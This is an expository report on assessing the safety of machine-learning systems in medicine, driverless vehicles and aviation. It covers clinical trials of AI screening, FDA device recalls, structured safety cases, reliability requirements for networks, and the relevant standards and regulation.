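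The MASAI trial is still strong evidence that a learned component can take over part of a safety-critical job. One or two radiologists with AI did about as well as two without it, or better, with much less work. The trial does not show how well the software would do alone.

### Mixed results in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

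Some trials have found no clear benefit. ReachMD, a medical news site, describes a German trial of 914 patients at five private practices, in which AI did not significantly improve detection by experienced doctors. If the detection rate without AI was around 30 percent, the trial had about a three-in-four chance of detecting an improvement of 8.1 percentage points, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The result is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit.

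AI also did not significantly improve adenoma detection in CADLY2, an international trial of patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, the patients were at expert centres, and the software was no better than the experts at telling which growths could become cancerous. Both trials involved skilled doctors, who may have missed few growths that AI could have found. But in a three-year Japanese study, AI raised detection among doctors with both high and low detection rates, so skill may not fully explain the results.

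It is also unclear how much the extra adenomas matter, because many are tiny and finding them may prevent few cancers. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, the study did not randomise patients, and invasive cancers are often large and hard to overlook, so a difference between the two groups of patients is at least as likely an explanation.

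A conference abstract reported by HMP Global Learning Network suggests the opposite. Between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, 0.11 percent of patients had bowel cancer in the period when AI was in use, compared with 0.21 percent before. This comparison was not randomised either, and other aspects of care may have improved over the same years. If AI halves the number of later cancers, a randomised trial with about 50,000 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

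### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain it.

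Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they rely on AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

If AI weakens doctors' skills, trials can overstate its benefits, because the same doctors often also perform the examinations without AI. At the Polish clinics, the detection rate was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it over the same months. In a trial, this would appear as a gain of 2.9 points, although the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the clinics had AI. Doctors who have lost some skill would also be a weaker backup when the software fails.

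But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. That would also help explain why the detection rate with AI was lower than the original rate, although this difference could be due to chance. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, since the two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest declines.

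The Japanese study found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving in examinations without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. The doctors might have improved more if they had never used AI, and all worked at one hospital. So it remains uncertain whether AI caused the Polish decline. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

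### Other hospitals, new versions and rare harms

A trial's results may not apply at another hospital. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists, so its results are less informative about a country where only one reads each mammogram. Patients, equipment and working habits also differ between hospitals. To check whether a model works well despite these differences, researchers can use external validation, testing the finished model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data.

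The best-known failure in an external test is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the model, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). In the 2021 test, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. If 7 percent of patients had sepsis, about seven out of eight alerts would have been false. These figures do not apply to later versions of the model, which need their own external tests.

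Abulibdeh and colleagues also describe IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose treatment recommendations matched doctors' decisions in 33 percent of cancer cases in Denmark and 12 percent of stomach cancer cases in China. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in national guidelines or available drugs rather than mistakes, although a recommendation is still of little use if doctors can't follow it.

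New versions create a similar problem. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. Version 2.1 would also send a different set of mammograms to a second radiologist, and MASAI can't show how that would affect patients. Regulators can approve some updates in advance, but that doesn't extend the trial's results to later versions.

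Several AI systems have almost identical accuracy on Norwegian screening data, according to the same study. They give a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it about 92 to 93 percent of the time. This may be close to the limit of what a model can do with mammograms alone, since some interval cancers become visible only after the screening. If so, a larger model would add little, and hospitals might gain more by improving how radiologists and AI work together.

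Even MASAI was too small to detect very rare harms. If none of the 53,043 women in the AI group had suffered a particular harm, the zero-failure rule would show only that it affects fewer than about one woman in 17,700. A fault that harms one woman in 100,000 would probably not have appeared in the trial, but it would harm 50 women a year in a programme that screens five million annually.

### Authorised devices and their recalls

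Most medical AI reaches the market without a published trial. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counts 1,614 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list as of September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology. All but 61 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Even after the Epic model's failure, this route does not generally require a new trial on patients.

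None of the listed devices uses generative AI, according to Mesko. The FDA (2026) asked for comments, in an August discussion paper, on how to evaluate devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterwards.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that half of the devices had reported clinical performance studies at the time of approval, while another quarter were explicitly reported to have none. Most of the studies used past records, and only 2 percent were randomised trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness.

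Their count is probably too low. It includes no trial known to have been run solely in one country outside the United States, so it seems to have missed MASAI, which tested FDA-cleared software. The researchers looked for trial registrations in the FDA's summaries, which are unlikely to include trials that universities ran after clearance. But even if the true number were several times higher, most devices would still have no trial.

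Recalls are one of the few public signs of problems with these devices. As with Waymo's cars, a recall may mean a correction rather than removal from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

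That percentage may exaggerate the early risk, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. When Lee and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that 3.4 percent of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. The risk therefore falls from about 3.4 percent in the first year to 1.6 percent a year over the next two and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that. Recalls are still most common early on, which suggests that ordinary use soon reveals faults that the clearance process missed.

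Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link among 903 devices after accounting for other differences between them. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

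Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of standalone programs. Some recalls therefore have nothing to do with a learned component. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of usage problems, such as people using the software in ways the manufacturer did not expect.

Neither study counts how many patients each device examined, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the recalls. This also makes it hard to compare manufacturers. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But their devices may also be in more hospitals, so more people would notice a fault.

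## Safety cases, standards and the decision to deploy

Someone has to decide whether a learned system is safe enough to use. The developer may have benchmark scores, simulated miles, a few proofs and some test-track results, but these are not directly comparable and none is sufficient alone. Safety engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a neural network.

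### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact relevant to a claim, such as a test result. An argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones.

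Suppose a company wants to run low-speed driverless shuttles on a few city streets. The part of its safety case about pedestrians might look like this.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters |
| Argument | It fails to brake only if the camera network and a separate radar brake both miss the pedestrian |
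| Claim about the camera | The network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 varied encounters without a miss |
| Claim about the radar | The radar brake misses fewer than one in 100 of the pedestrians that the network misses |
| Evidence | 300 encounters in which the network missed the pedestrian and the radar brake worked |

The claim about the radar concerns only pedestrians that the network misses, so the company can multiply the two rates without assuming that the channels fail independently. But if the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the company needs about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 misses. By the zero-failure rule, that many encounters would be enough to test the main claim directly. Dividing the claim saves testing only if the company can find misses faster, perhaps by searching recordings for difficult scenes, and can argue that those misses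 are typical. The table contains no such argument, and a reviewer should ask for one.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A reviewer might object, for example, that the 3,000 encounters included hardly any fog. In *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a detector found 65 percent of the people in a large set of street photographs, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Leaving out those 22 people raises the average only from 65.32 to 65.36 percent, so a reviewer could not detect the problem from the average.

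The company could respond by excluding fog from the operational domain and keeping the shuttles in their depot when visibility falls below a set distance. It would need evidence that this works, because fog can form along the route after a shuttle has left. The company might also add a rule that a shuttle pulls over when the range of its laser sensor drops, and test that rule too. If a doubt remains, the reviewers record it, and whoever decides on approval has to either accept the doubt openly or refuse to approve the shuttle.

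### From a system target to a network requirement

The limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 was arbitrary. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a limit from a system's safety target, using the example of a system that warns pilots when their airplane is taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Pilots already watch for these signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai analyzes the other possible causes of a missing warning and concludes that the learned component may fail to report a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations.

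The next step is to work out how many images the network can process while the airplane still has room to stop before the sign. The airplane taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the airplane by 6 metres per second squared. The airplane therefore travels about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. Detection starts 85 metres from the sign, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. In that time the network processes 12 images.

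The component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then

probability of failure = sum of C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ for *k* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images from 12. The result equals the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which reduces the probability of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Developers also have to show that the miss rate they measure is close to the true one. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent test images would put it within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

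A network that misses a tenth of its images therefore seems good enough for a component that is allowed to fail once in 5,000 operations. Almost all of the difference between those rates comes from assuming that successive images are independent, as in the earlier example of a car's camera. Pai acknowledges that this is not true of a moving camera, but considers the assumption acceptable for setting requirements, as long as developers don't rely on it when checking whether a network meets them.

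This defence is only partly convincing. Suppose the network misses every image in the 1 percent of operations with glare, and 9 percent of images in the rest. Its average miss rate is 9.9 percent, which meets the requirement, but the component fails in 1 percent of operations, 50 times the allowance. Pai also keeps the original limit of one failure in 5,000 operations as a requirement, and testing against that limit would reveal the problem. The test would take about 15,000 operations without a failure, by the zero-failure rule. The derived figure is most useful for rejecting weak networks early, before anyone pays for that test.

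The requirements are also somewhat too lenient because they ignore false alarms, as Pai points out. A pilot who gets several false warnings a day may start to ignore the real ones.

### How much credit to give the network

Developers writing a safety case have to choose how much of the argument should rest on the learned component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a range of positions. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers train, test and restrict a network until they can claim that the network itself is safe. Under the dependability perspective, the safety case relies little or not at all on the network, and simpler systems guard against its mistakes.

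Bloomfield and Rushby favour a dependability approach. They argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence and that engineers also need to understand how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for a trained network. Conventional safety engineering relies mainly on avoiding faults, but for AI they would rely on tolerating faults and, where some failures are acceptable, recovering from them. They regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

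The network's reliability requirement can become testable when the safety case relies on the network for only part of the system's reliability. If the system is allowed to fail once in a million demands, and a conventionally built guard fails once in 10,000, the network has to handle 99 percent of the demands on which the guard fails. A developer can check this with a few hundred such demands, though they may be hard to find.

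A vehicle's safety case almost always has to give the network some credit, because a guard has to perceive other road users and may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting the learned guards with layers of simpler or different systems, the last of them conventionally engineered. They also warn against defining the system too narrowly, because many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. A safety case that covered only Waymo's cars, for example, would have left out the remote staff who struggled to keep up during the San Francisco power cut.

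Lee, Zhu and colleagues focus on language models and other general-purpose AI. Engineers writing a classical safety case assume a stable design whose hazards they can list in advance. But developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it, there may be no agreed right answers to test it against, and an outside supplier may update it in ways the owner can't control. The 2026 proposal therefore sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provides templates for common problems. Where there are no agreed right answers, for instance, a developer can argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces.

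This classification could help a reviewer notice that a case contains plenty of test results but no evidence from actual use. It doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. A claim that a system is "no worse than before" is weak if nobody measured how safe the old process was. The worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it shows little about how well the templates would suit a car or an airplane.

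### Updating a safety case from field data

A safety case can become out of date when roads, patients or software change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses safety performance indicators to keep the case current. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against a particular claim in the case.

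Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. For the 5 people detected and 17 missed in fog, they are 0.21, 0.71 and 0.08 respectively. With 100 times as many people in the same proportions, uncertainty would fall below 0.001.

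Herd and Heinemann applied the method to a network that had detected 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in testing. In simulated driving, a monitor examined ten frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. Adding ten bad frames to the earlier results would have lowered belief only from 95.6 to 95.2 percent. Herd and Heinemann wanted a faster response, so their rule also moves belief directly to disbelief whenever violations occur. Confidence then recovers slowly as good frames accumulate.

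The extra penalty makes the figure more useful as an alarm, but it can no longer be read as the probability that the claim is true. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, so confidence in the claim would keep rising while a car waited beside a clearly visible row of cones, even though this is effectively one observation. The simulation gave the monitor the position of every cone. On a real road, that information would have to come from another source, such as a second sensor or later review of the recordings.

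CUBICS, the method that revealed the detector's trouble with fog, estimates the detection rate and its uncertainty separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. If a car's estimated probability of rain is 80 percent, 0.8 of each observation counts towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. The method can then combine the estimates, weighting each by how often its conditions occur. For detecting people, this gives the same 65 percent rate as pooling all the data, but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little data some conditions have.

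Herd and colleagues want engineers to use these opinions to decide whether a situation needs a better network or just more data. They say fog at dawn or dusk needs just more data, which seems too generous. If the 22 detections were independent, even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval would be only about 45 percent. But several of the people may have appeared in the same photograph, which would weaken that conclusion.

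For very rare situations, the estimates depend mostly on the starting assumption. The test photographs contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS starts from a detection rate of 50 percent and, with only this one observation, lowers its estimate to 33 percent. Conservative Bayesian inference would be more cautious, because it assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Rare situations also multiply quickly, since ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. The researchers suggest grouping these in a hierarchy, but the hierarchy would still omit any danger that nobody thought to list.

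### Confirmation bias and false precision

Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that an earlier safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

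Defeaters are one reply to this criticism, since they require the authors to look for reasons their case might fail. They work better if someone other than the developer looks for those reasons. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited outside firm check each case before approval. The check may still be weak if the developer pays the reviewers and chooses which data they see. In Leveson's own method of analysis, engineers start by asking how a system could become unsafe. They can use this method alongside a safety case to find defeaters.

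Attaching numbers to a case also risks hiding uncertainty. If a case rests on 20 claims and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, their confidence that all 20 are true could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how their doubts are related. A single figure for the whole case would not show that range. Some of the inputs also depend on judgement. Herd and Heinemann, for example, added uncertainty to their cone detector's test result to allow for possible problems with the data, and another team might reasonably have added more or less.

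Supporters of numerical methods can reply that engineers make such judgements anyway, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Herd and colleagues don't try to calculate a figure for a whole vehicle. They note that industrial safety cases usually combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. This is easier to defend, because reviewers can compare one component's detection rate with a target or use the numbers to find the weakest claim. None of these methods could justify a claim of 98.7 percent confidence that a car is safe.

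### What the rules require

For driverless cars, the standard closest to a full safety case is UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a safety case built on claims. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. Trucks were added in this edition, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 is voluntary and sets no maximum crash rate, so each company has to choose a target and defend it.

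ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they set the acceptable level themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in cars, including how to manage training data and argue that a learned component is safe. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full ISO standard.

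Aviation has stricter approval rules but has not finished adapting them to machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need to cover. SAE then drafted one with EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE also planned a report for mid-2027 on how the standard applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

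The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications are general. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

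EASA grades AI from level 0, which gathers information without any link to decisions, to level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention. Its March 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works under their oversight. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA wants to go further by excluding "black box" systems whose decisions people cannot understand or track. A strict reading of this exclusion would rule out most deep networks.

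None of the car standards gives a maximum failure rate for a network. Pai expects aviation regulators to require developers to connect a network's performance to the safety target for the whole system, as in the runway sign example. Such a rule would be an advance, provided regulators also ask for tests on realistic image sequences.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. It requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it gives no figures for most uses. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components of water or electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For cars and aircraft, the Act works mainly through each sector's own rules, which is why EASA has drafted specifications.

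### Changes after approval

Regulators have traditionally expected manufacturers to control each version of a safety-critical system and test it again after a change. Learned components make this expensive, because developers may want to retrain them every few weeks. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, such as retraining a program on images from a new model of scanner, without a new application. Similarly, the EU AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one.

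These plans are only as good as their tests. Ma and colleagues found that retraining can change many of a model's answers while its accuracy stays almost the same. A plan that checked only average accuracy could therefore allow a new version that made many new mistakes but corrected a similar number of old ones. A stricter plan would also limit how many correct answers may become wrong, with separate limits for dangerous situations.

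US car regulation depends less on advance approval than aviation regulation does. The National Academies committee notes that aviation regulators usually get involved early in development, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, so that regulators don't have to wait for an accident before investigating. It also suggests review boards like those that oversee medical research on people.

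### The evidence still missing

The committee's research agenda identifies ten gaps. For the shuttle company, filling them would supply evidence that its safety case currently lacks.

| Research needed | What it could help the shuttle company show |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting data | The training data covers the people and streets on the route |
| Benchmarks divided into scenarios, with the severity of harm in each | Which missed pedestrians are in the most danger |
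| Learning methods for changing conditions | The network still works when the mix of weather and traffic changes |
| Ways to prevent or detect misleading patterns | The network responds to the person and not to the crossing |
| Explanations that work at large scale | Why the network missed a particular person |
| A general way to express uncertainty about complex predictions | How sure the network is of a pedestrian's whole path |
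| A general way to calibrate that uncertainty | The stated uncertainty matches what pedestrians do |
| Better verification of networks | The network behaves correctly for every image in a useful set |
| Evaluation of complete systems throughout their lives | The shuttle remains safe after an update |
| Measures and safeguards for particular situations | Each known danger has a suitable limit |

Researchers have made progress on parts of the agenda since it came out. The committee named VGG-16 as a challenge for verifiers, and the winner of the 2026 competition solved every problem it was given for that network. CUBICS is a step towards separate measures for each situation. The National Academies committee considers evaluating complete systems a larger gap than evaluating models, and there is less progress to report on it. More compute can help with verification and simulation, but deciding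 which harms matter most and collecting recordings of wheelchair users in fog take other kinds of work.

### Two standards of acceptance

Even with complete evidence, someone has to decide how safe a system must be. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which a learned system must be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional system it replaces. For a driverless car, this usually means having fewer crashes than the average human driver. A different standard requires the car to pose no unreasonable risk in any known situation.

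The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a regulator considers a risk unreasonable if it is more than twice the human rate in the same situation. The table gives invented injury crash rates per million miles.

| Situation | Human drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, 99% of miles | 3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Near stopped school buses, 1% of miles | 3 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

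Car A has 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on average, but it fails the second standard because it is more than three times as dangerous near school buses. Car B passes the second standard in both situations but is slightly worse than human drivers overall. As with Waymo's recurring faults, restricting where the car drives could solve the problem, because Car A would pass both standards if it reliably avoided stopped school buses.

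A limit for each situation also needs much more evidence than an average does. To show with 95 percent confidence that Car A's rate near school buses is below twice the human rate, the company would need 500,000 miles near buses without an injury crash, which would take about 50 million miles of driving in total. Whether the car passes can also depend on how finely the regulator divides situations. Broad categories may hide a dangerous fault in an average, while very narrow ones may never have enough data. Tests for known situations will miss a danger that nobody has identified, although it will raise the average crash rate once it causes injuries.

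Waymo uses elements of both standards. It says it releases software only after weighing several kinds of evidence, including hazard analysis, predicted crash rates and tests in simulated conflicts, and finding an absence of unreasonable risk. In the simulated conflicts, it has compared its software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired or distracted, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The fault behind its school bus recall would hardly have affected its average crash rate. Outsiders would need the pass mark for each test and the faulty release's results to judge whether the process should have caught the fault.
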